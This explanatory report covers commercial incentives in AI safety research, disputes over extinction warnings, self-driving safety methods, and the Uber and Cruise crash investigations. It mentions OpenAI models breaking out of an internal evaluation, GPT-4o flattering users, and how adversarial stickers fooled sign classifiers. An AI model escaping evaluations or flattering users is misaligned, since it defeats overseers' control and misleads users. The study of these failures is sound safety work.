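Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best able to study harm from their products have the least incentive to do so publicly. A company may find in its logs that its chatbot is biased or manipulates people, but publishing this would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue. They mention lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. None of the 22 papers on behavioural risks in their sample covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

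Universities have nearly the same gap, although they don't sell chatbots. About 94% of their papers on generative AI also fall outside the high-stakes areas. Of the 22 behavioural papers, 16 were academic, so universities overlooked addiction as well. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to estimate what share of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with issues after release. The estimates were only about 15–35%, with little difference between companies and universities.

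*Brainrot* (2026) similarly argues that both research papers and large technology companies' safety initiatives overlook addiction and the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. It examined safety papers on generative AI at leading research conferences, where their number rose from about 600 in 2022 to over 2,000 in 2025. Both these papers and the companies' initiatives focused mainly on information hazards, discrimination and hate speech.

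Universities may share the gap partly because academics can't study conversations that companies won't release. Lack of access doesn't explain all of it, though, since researchers could interview people who feel dependent on a chatbot without using company logs.

Company labs may also study training methods because they are best placed to do so. But this doesn't explain their neglect of research on models after release. Companies hold almost all the data on how people use their models, so if they chose topics this way, they would publish more of this research than universities do. Such research is possible, since Anthropic's tool Clio analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. But Clio covered only people using Anthropic's own app, not the businesses that build products on its models.

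Companies may have done some of the missing research without publishing it. A company can discover a fault in its model from users' conversations, fix it and never write a paper. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay private, because publishing a defence may help attackers defeat it. Companies may also hold back work that would help competitors or embarrass the company. A count of papers therefore can't show whether companies neglected a subject or kept their work on it private.

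The sorting of the papers may also be unreliable. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to confirm which papers were about safety and to assign each to one of eight categories. They give the model's name inconsistently, which makes the work harder to repeat. The model also put several papers on flattery and persuasion under alignment, so the category for risks after release has fewer papers than it should. These errors don't affect the 4% and 6% figures, which came from the keyword search. Another count, *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, gave a language model only the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, which leaves even more room for mistakes.

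The breakdown by topic is better evidence of commercial influence than the totals. Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, is the only large area where companies publish proportionally more than universities, by about two to one. Customers notice these faults and complain about them. Relative to their output, companies publish much less than universities on misinformation and medical uses, where much of the harm may fall on people who aren't their customers. This pattern fits what Delaney and colleagues say about usefulness. But companies and universities publish about the same proportion of their work on behavioural risks, which a company that profits from engagement has an obvious reason to ignore.

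Companies also devote a slightly larger share of their generative AI research to safety than the universities do, 16% compared with 12%. This suggests that commercial pressure does not discourage safety research in general, and at most pushes it towards certain subjects.

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrates what can happen when a company neglects a safety problem. Users complained that the updated model agreed with almost anything they told it. OpenAI admitted that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although it was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. According to the AI Disclosures Project, the company had also put favourable results from user trials ahead of its expert testers' doubts.

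Anthropic had already published work showing that people sometimes prefer a well-written, flattering answer to a correct one, and that training on their feedback probably teaches models to flatter. Training on human feedback, the industry's most popular kind of safety research, can therefore cause a safety problem. Despite this research, OpenAI had not required new versions to pass a test for flattery.

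Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, considers the episode an honest technical mistake. He says OpenAI's culture is to provide useful answers, even if it could earn more by keeping people engaged. The AI Disclosures Project replies that, even if he is right, competition for market share explains why OpenAI released the update so quickly despite conflicting results. The test was missing, but neither side has shown why.

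### Do warnings of extreme risk serve the labs?

Strauss and colleagues blame money, but they also think many people in company labs are preoccupied with existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. Someone who expects this will study the model itself and may find a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager less urgent. Some critics go further and argue that warnings about existential risk are good for business.

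In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous enough to need regulation and independent testing, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that investors who have spent so much need to believe that they are buying an immensely powerful technology. A technology that could end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but says that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

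Another criticism is that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says they push aside dangers such as the military use of AI, which already kills people. In the same report, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, argues that the largest companies can use safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest investment.

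A related argument concerns Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which are often cheaper to use than American models. A Mozilla report from September 2026 estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" for American companies to call for slower development, but she also thinks their safety concerns are genuine. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute agrees that the concerns are genuine, though in the same article he worries about a "safety cartel".

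Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks all of these stories are "clearly false". He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also shows that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology.

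Several people have also given up money, or stood to lose it, to speak about these dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Alexander cites him as an expert with no ties to a major AI company, but he is better evidence that people resign over the dangers.

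The resignations are strong evidence of sincerity, because people rarely give up that much money to promote a former employer. They are much weaker evidence that the company doesn't benefit. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety efforts. Kokotajlo, who advised Coxon before he resigned, believes the danger is real but also says the companies' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will. His testimony supports Alexander on sincerity and the critics on whether the companies benefit.

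A sincere warning can still be wrong. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that the insiders really do believe they may be building something that will end humanity, but that other people needn't believe them. The argument should rest on the evidence for the risk.

Financial motives are little help in judging warnings about the risks, because people on both sides of the argument make money from AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, complains of excessive alarm about AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should be equally suspicious of Huang's and LeCun's reassurances.

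Among the 80 papers, Delaney and colleagues found one on model organisms and three on power-seeking. They thought research on model organisms could damage a company's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. If frightening people were a reliable way to sell AI, companies might be expected to publish more demonstrations of dangerous models. The critics could reply that a general warning carries little risk and makes all AI sound powerful, whereas an experiment can embarrass a particular company. Both interpretations fit the numbers, which predate the warnings of 2026.

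The warnings plausibly help the labs commercially, but nobody quoted here has measured whether they raise sales or share prices. The claim that companies issue them for that purpose has much less support. The companies' policy proposals are a better test of that claim than their tone, because some rules would restrict the companies themselves and others would mainly restrict their competitors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's centre for testing AI models, notes that the companies aren't asking for more oversight from that centre and prefer to choose their own evaluators. Anthropic answers that it has called for regulation for several years. OpenAI answers that it has paused training of its most advanced models, which is more persuasive than a speech because a pause delays its work and costs it money.

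## What have self-driving car programmes contributed to AI safety research?

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate safety problems. Google had been developing self-driving cars since 2009, and its engineers had to deal with several of the same problems at freeway speed. Cars encounter situations that their training data didn't cover. Their software can be confident and wrong, and its most serious failures may be too rare to show up in testing. The person supposed to supervise the car may also stop paying attention.

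University researchers ran the best-known experiments on the first two problems, using road signs as a convenient test. Car companies contributed mainly engineering methods, such as a formula for a safe following distance. They also adopted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AI developers have begun to use safety cases too.

### The driver who stops watching

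In 2012 Google tested a Level 3 car that drove itself in a single freeway lane but needed a driver who could take over immediately. During internal testing, drivers trusted the car too much and didn't watch the road carefully enough to take control safely, according to Waymo's first safety report, *On the Road to Fully Self-Driving*.

In what Waymo calls the "handoff problem", a passenger has to become a driver within seconds, often in a difficult situation and with little idea of what led up to it. Improving the car can make this worse, because someone who hasn't touched the wheel for weeks has less reason to stay alert than someone who has to correct the steering every few minutes.

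The problem was part of why Google removed the driver's role altogether. When equipment fails, a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop without human help, so Waymo fitted a second computer that can take over from the first, as well as backup steering and braking.

Waymo doesn't report how many drivers took part or how it measured their attention. The document that describes the finding also promotes fully self-driving cars, which Waymo was developing, over the driver-assistance systems that other companies were selling. But the finding also counted against a system that Google had built and could probably have sold sooner.

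The same weakness affects any safeguard that depends on a person watching a machine that usually works, such as an employee who approves an AI agent's actions one by one. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a safeguard that doesn't rely on someone responding: the affected training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. A Level 4 car does something similar when it stops after a fault, though stopping is easier for a training run because a car may have traffic behind it.

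### Unfamiliar roads and altered signs

Car companies deal with unfamiliar conditions partly by keeping the car away from them. Engineers define an operational design domain, the area and conditions in which the car may drive, and test the car for those. This limits what *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift, because the car mostly meets situations like the ones its developers prepared for. Waymo decides separately about each new environment and monitors the cars afterwards, according to its own *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

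Unusual events still happen inside the boundary, and someone may cause them on purpose. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and made a neural network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, as described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Eight of the nine authors worked only at universities, and the ninth also worked at Samsung.

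They began with photographs of stop signs taken from various distances and angles, and artificially varied the cropping and brightness. An algorithm then searched for one pattern that would produce the wrong label in all the images, since a pattern that worked on a single photograph might fail when the camera moved. The algorithm restricted the pattern to graffiti-like patches in the places where the network was most vulnerable, and favoured colours that a printer could reproduce.

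In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and the network misread it every time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph, filming with a smartphone, and the network misread it in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Similar stickers made a second network misread the sign from 12 of the 15 positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames.

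These success rates are high, but the researchers tested two networks they had built themselves, not a production car, and had full access to the networks' internal workings. They also cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped the pictures semi-randomly, the first network gave the intended wrong answer about 70% of the time.

The experiment also shows why it is hard for a car to detect its own uncertainty. A neural network gives each answer a confidence score, and a car could slow down whenever the score is low. The first network's wrong answers scored between 37% and 79%, so a high threshold might have flagged them. But the second network's score was above 90% in eight of the 12 positions where it made the intended mistake.

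A car therefore needs another way to check what it sees. Waymo's cars carry detailed maps that include stop signs, so in principle the software could detect when a doctored sign conflicts with the map. This wouldn't help with a temporary stop sign, which the car has to recognise without the map.

Other researchers soon questioned how far the result applied, for example in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign within a whole street scene, whereas the networks in the sticker experiment received cropped pictures. Eykholt and colleagues shared their data with these critics and later reported that an improved version of the attack also worked on a detector.

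Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, accepted that stickers on a road sign could make a self-driving car misread it, but doubted that anyone who wanted to crash a car would use them. Designing the stickers takes expertise, and they may not fool the software in a real car, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Cars also have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down, junctions where a sign is missing, and pedestrians with road signs printed on their T-shirts. A car that can handle all this is already fairly safe when it misreads a sign.

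They also criticised more than 50 papers on defences, nearly all of which assumed that an attacker could change an image only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make imperceptible changes, but found no convincing example. Spammers, for instance, can design a new image instead. A network that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary stop signs less accurately might even make a car more dangerous.

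The comparison with a fallen sign slightly understates the danger of the sticker attack. Human drivers can see that a sign is down, and someone will probably report it, but stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for months. The stickers also cause a stop sign to be classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign, which could be worse than having no sign. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny.

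Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain and the fifth at Princeton. The four at Google had a conflict of interest, since Google and Waymo have the same parent company, and a company that runs driverless cars benefits if people worry less about altered signs. But the argument doesn't depend on private data, so readers can judge it themselves. Accepting it would also require more of carmakers than defending against stickers would, because a car has to remain safe even when the sign is missing.

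*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Many of these systems remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to succeed at every moment when the system might detect it.

How a car combines readings from successive frames makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over several frames, and an attack that works on 84.8% of frames would succeed in almost every vote. If one correct reading is enough to defeat the attack, it would succeed over ten independent readings only about 19% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because successive frames of one sign aren't really independent. The system's memory of earlier frames could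 also help someone who puts up a fake sign, because one false detection may be enough.

*Whose Safety?* found that robustness and related defensive work made up a growing share of AI safety papers up to 2025, though its count isn't specific to cars.

### Rare events and thirty billion miles

A driverless car might work well for years before it makes a fatal mistake, so a company has to test it over a very long distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimated that distance at Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems. They took the human rate to be one fatal accident per million hours of driving and assumed that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, or one fatal accident per billion hours. Testing a car for a billion hours at 30 mph would mean driving it 30 billion miles.

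Suppose a car has a fatal accident once per billion hours on average. The paper proves that the chance of it having none in the first billion hours is at least 14%, and for events this rare the exact figure is about 37%. A billion hours without a fatal accident therefore isn't enough to tell this car from one that never has them. If the company then changes the planning software, it has to restart the count, because the new version may have a fault that the old one lacked.

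Simulation doesn't fully solve the problem. A simulator might predict accidents accurately for one version of the software, but the next version may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulator's designers never modelled how people react to that behaviour, the simulation won't reveal the danger. Developers face much the same problem when they test a new AI model on situations that caused trouble for the last one.

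Most of the 30 billion miles comes from the choice of a thousandfold target. By the same method, a company would need about 30 million miles to show that its car is as good as a human driver. Less serious crashes also happen far more often than fatal ones, so statistics on them become informative after far fewer miles.

Mobileye had a commercial reason to dismiss mileage as evidence, although the probability calculation is correct. If regulators had judged cars by mileage, Waymo would have had an advantage. Waymo's first safety report, from about the same time, advertised 3.5 million miles on public roads and 2.5 billion simulated miles in 2016 alone, and claimed that Waymo was building "the world's most experienced driver".

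### Mobileye's rule for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method for proving that a car's decisions are safe. Existing engineering standards dealt with broken hardware and software bugs, but a car with neither can still decide to do something dangerous. RSS sets rules for those decisions, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The first rule is "Do not hit someone from behind".

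Imagine two cars on a straight, single-lane road. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind, which hasn't reacted yet, is still accelerating. The safe distance is the gap that the second car needs if it is to stop without touching the first:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The car behind is travelling at speed v and the car in front at speed u. During the response time ρ, the car behind accelerates at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most B. If the calculated distance is negative, the safe distance is zero.

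Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² (b). The car in front brakes at 8 m/s² (B). Before braking, the car behind covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. By then it is moving at 21 m/s and needs about 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

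If the gap gets any smaller, the rule classes the situation as dangerous. After its response time, the car behind must brake at rate b or harder until the gap is safe again. The paper proves that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

The proof works for any parameter values, but the distance depends heavily on the values chosen. Each row in this table after the first changes one assumption in the example.

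| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
| Own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Car in front brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |
| No limit on how hard the car in front can brake | 65.4 m |

A car following 25 metres behind another breaks the rule if b is 4 m/s² but obeys it if b is 6 m/s², so whoever sets b decides whether that car counts as safe. If a company sets b at 6 m/s² but the car manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, the permitted following distance of 22 metres is too short. In the worst case, the car will hit the one in front at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

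A company that sells driving systems has reasons to prefer shorter following distances. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a very defensive car would block traffic, which would limit how widely companies could deploy such cars. They also suggest that the braking rate b can be higher for a robotic car because it brakes more effectively than a typical human driver. They may be right, but a higher b also shortens the required distance, which is in such a company's interest.

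Mobileye's researchers say openly that the parameters in their formula trade safety against usefulness, and they ask regulators to set the values. This would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest. Mobileye could still gain if regulators adopted its formula, since the second half of the paper describes a driving system designed to comply with it.

Other researchers have checked the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses theorem-proving software to prove that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. It also converts the model into code for testing in simulation. Checking the mathematics can reveal mistakes in the reasoning, but it can't show that 4 m/s² is the right value for a wet winter road.

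RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the difference between them is social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. For example, an engineer can't determine whether pulling into a gap between two cars is rude just by measuring the gap.

RSS is also an example of multi-agent safety research, which Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little incentive to do, partly because blame is hard to assign. Mobileye wrote rules for assigning blame, and its paper says there would be no accidents if every road user followed them. On real roads, where not everyone does, the rules are meant to ensure only that the car doesn't cause an accident. That assurance is more valuable to a manufacturer facing a lawsuit than to a passenger injured by somebody else's car.

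### How a safety case works

A mathematical proof covers only part of what can go wrong with a car. To decide whether the whole vehicle is ready, a company has to combine proofs with test results, simulations and records from the road. A safety case sets out how this evidence is supposed to support that decision.

For automated cars, the top-level claim in *Risk Management Core* (2023) is that, within the car's operational design domain, the actual risk is lower than the unreasonable level of risk. This is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims. For a robotaxi that works at night in one district, they might claim that it detects pedestrians in the dark, can stop in time, and pulls over safely if its main computer fails.

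Each smaller claim needs evidence and an argument that connects the two. Suppose the company has run 500 night-time tests with dummies on a closed track. The dummies may have been easier to see than a person in a dark coat, so the company has to explain why the tests are still a good guide to real streets. *Risk Management Core* uses the term "primary argument" for the link between evidence and claim. It also calls for confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the process that produced the evidence.

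This structure lets a critic find the weakest step in the argument. An outsider can object to the dummies, for example, whereas a bare report that the car passed 500 tests would leave little to dispute. The company still writes the case and chooses the evidence, so it can leave out a hazard it would rather not discuss.

Waymo uses the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence, according to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025). The company defines hazards and sets an acceptable level for each. It then applies its own Case Credibility Assessment to address doubts about whether the argument is reasonable and trustworthy. Waymo also keeps reassessing the case as it gathers experience, which is sensible because no company can observe every rare event before release. As a result, some of the evidence comes from cars that are already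 carrying passengers.

### Safety cases for AI models

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases were already common in aviation and nuclear power before anyone applied them to advanced AI. In *Safety Cases*, an early proposal for doing so, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) described four kinds of argument a developer could use to justify the claim that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The most straightforward is that the system is totally unable to cause one. A developer might support this by giving experts a model without its safeguards and showing that they still can't get it to do anything catastrophic.

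In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". That condition is hard to meet for general-purpose models, because developers sell them for use in almost any context.

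On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

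Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each could veto the training run, IT之家 reported. This is a stronger check than a majority vote, since the head of safety could stop a run alone. But all the reviewers would work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI also suggested that the performance reviews of managers in charge of training should cover their safety cases and their response to incidents. That would give those managers a personal interest in careful work, though they would still have one in finishing the run.

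OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes the company has introduced.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A robotaxi company can limit its safety claim to one district and certain kinds of weather. The developer of a general-purpose model can't easily do this, because the same model may answer a medical question, write code for a bank and act as an agent inside another company's software. The developer could forbid most of these uses, but then it would no longer be selling a general-purpose model.

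OpenAI's decision to start with training avoids some of this difficulty. A company controls what the model can reach during training, so the model has something like a bounded operating area. But a model, unlike a robotaxi, may try to leave that area, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of an internal evaluation in the Hugging Face incident. A safety case for training therefore needs evidence that the model can't get out, and that evidence may not apply to a more capable successor.

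Harm from cars is also easier to count. Waymo sorts the dangers it works on into five areas, from bad driving decisions to electrical hazards for technicians. Engineers who disagree about how safe a car should be can still agree on what a collision is. They can also compare the risk per hour or per mile with that of human drivers.

It isn't clear what unit should replace the mile when measuring the risk of a general-purpose model. Two conversations of the same length may carry very different risks, and many of the model's tasks have no obvious human benchmark. A developer can make "actual risk is lower than unreasonable risk" the top-level claim of its safety case, but it may have no agreed way to measure either risk.

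Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, which gives the developer a more definite claim to defend but leaves out most of the everyday harm that users might suffer. Catastrophes are also so rare that a clean record is even weaker evidence of safety than it is for cars. A developer can argue without such a record that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, but this argument becomes harder to make as models become more capable.

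## How do parent companies pay for self-driving research, and what follows from that dependence?

A self-driving programme pays for the test drives, simulations and engineers behind its safety case years before fares can cover its costs. A parent company usually makes up the difference. Managers then have to convince the parent company that the cars are making progress and the public that they are safe, and these aims can conflict. The best evidence of how managers handle this conflict comes from investigations into a fatal crash in Uber's programme in 2018 and a serious one in General Motors' programme in 2023. In both cases, investigators studied internal records and interviewed staff.

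### The owners and their money

Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). The deal valued the company at $126 billion, including the new money. Waymo named several outside investors, including Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, but called Alphabet its majority investor. It didn't publish the exact terms. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's contribution at $13 billion. If that is right, the outside investors supplied about $3 billion, enough to buy roughly 2.4% of the company at that valuation.

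The outside investors make the valuation more credible because Alphabet didn't set it alone. But Waymo is still almost as dependent on Alphabet, which apparently put up four-fifths of the money. Like Alphabet, the outside investors gain if the shares rise, so they aren't a neutral check on safety claims.

General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco company, in 2016 and still held about 79% of Cruise's holding company at the time of the 2023 crash. Uber started its own programme, the Advanced Technologies Group, in 2015, and by 2018 the group employed more than 1,000 people in five locations. The group had given free rides during earlier tests but stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so its work depended on Uber's willingness to keep paying for it.

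Other owners made similar arrangements. Ford and Volkswagen jointly backed a separate company, Argo AI, and Amazon owns the robotaxi company Zoox. Toyota pays for its own research institute, which doesn't have to launch a taxi service to justify its budget.

### Why the next payment matters

A rich owner can be good for safety because it can wait for profits and pay for backup brakes or another year of testing, which a small company might have to skip. But the programme's managers still need the owner's next payment, and it is easier to show the owner more cars, cities and driverless miles than a hazard that engineers removed before it hurt anyone. A delay to remove such a hazard may look like failure.

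General Motors' annual report for 2022 gave Cruise's goal as "to deliver its self-driving services as soon as possible", but in the same sentence called safety the "gating metric", the condition that Cruise had to meet before it expanded. A law firm's report on the 2023 crash, filed by Cruise (2024) with a California regulator, quotes the sentence. Cruise had begun driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them nine months later. It had since obtained permits in Phoenix and explored expanding to several other places, including Japan and Dubai.

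None of this proves that the pursuit of an owner's money made any car less safe. A manager may want to expand quickly simply because he believes his cars will save lives. Finding out whether the pressure affects safety requires examining decisions in which speed and caution conflicted, and who made them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

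The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. It was travelling at 44 mph. The software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed that the object was stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, alternately | Expected it to stay still or continue along the next lane |
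| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed that it was stationary, then that it would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then had to estimate her direction again from a single position, and it repeatedly failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The software also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber knew that people did this. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its human operators to watch for jaywalkers.

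Uber had programmed the one-second pause before braking because its engineers worried that the car would brake violently for something that wasn't there. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car didn't warn the operator that the pause had begun. When it ended, the software calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

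Besides the pause, Uber limited how fast the braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted deceleration of 7 m/s². The recorded speeds imply that a car braking under those limits from the moment it recognised the emergency would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With that change and no pause, the same calculation gives an impact at about 23 mph. These rough figures suggest that no single setting explains her death.

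The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the conditions on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

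Only the operator was left to prevent the crash, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for nearly a third of the trip. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked away for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

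The NTSB also treated her distraction as a predictable result of the job. Google had had the same problem with its own drivers in 2012. Uber had fitted cameras that could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, even though the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

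Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change let it run more test vehicles. Of all Uber's decisions, this one best fits the idea that visible progress can crowd out caution, because the company put more cars on the road with the same staff but removed the colleague who might have told an operator to put her phone away.

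Uber's self-driving group had no separate safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, although he lacked experience in safety management. He was therefore supposed to both keep the test cars running and judge whether the tests were too risky.

The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for these failures. It did not trace them to pressure from Uber's head office or fear of losing funding, and a well-funded group can neglect safety too. The case is strong evidence that Uber combined roles that should have been separate, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

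### Cruise's account of the October 2023 crash

Cruise's difficulties arose mainly from what its managers told people after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, and dragged her about 20 feet. An error in its map contributed, because it kept the software from detecting that the car was already in the outermost lane.

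The first news reports blamed Cruise and didn't mention the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise's executives had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first, and they set out to correct the story. One vice-president wrote that the company was "under siege". Shortly after midnight, the communications team wrote in a draft statement for reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The team didn't yet know that this was wrong.

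Senior managers learned the truth within hours. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity told colleagues in an internal chat that the car seemed to have moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed it, and the chief operating officer wrote to other leaders about it during the meeting. At a 6:45 a.m. meeting, the senior leadership team decided not to correct the public statement. Staff continued to give reporters the false account well into the afternoon, and several news outlets published it.

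The same morning, Cruise staff prepared to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to notes from the preparation, the deputy general counsel called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". The team decided to play a full 45-second video that showed the dragging, partly to avoid being accused of "hiding the ball". But the presenter's home internet connection made the video freeze or go blank, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed. NHTSA received the full video within hours.

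Much the same happened in other briefings. Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions afterwards, so the plan depended on the audience being able to see the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen an incomplete version and had learned about the dragging from another agency. A forensic review couldn't establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars.

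Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But they wrote that the evidence so far didn't establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had meant to mislead regulators.

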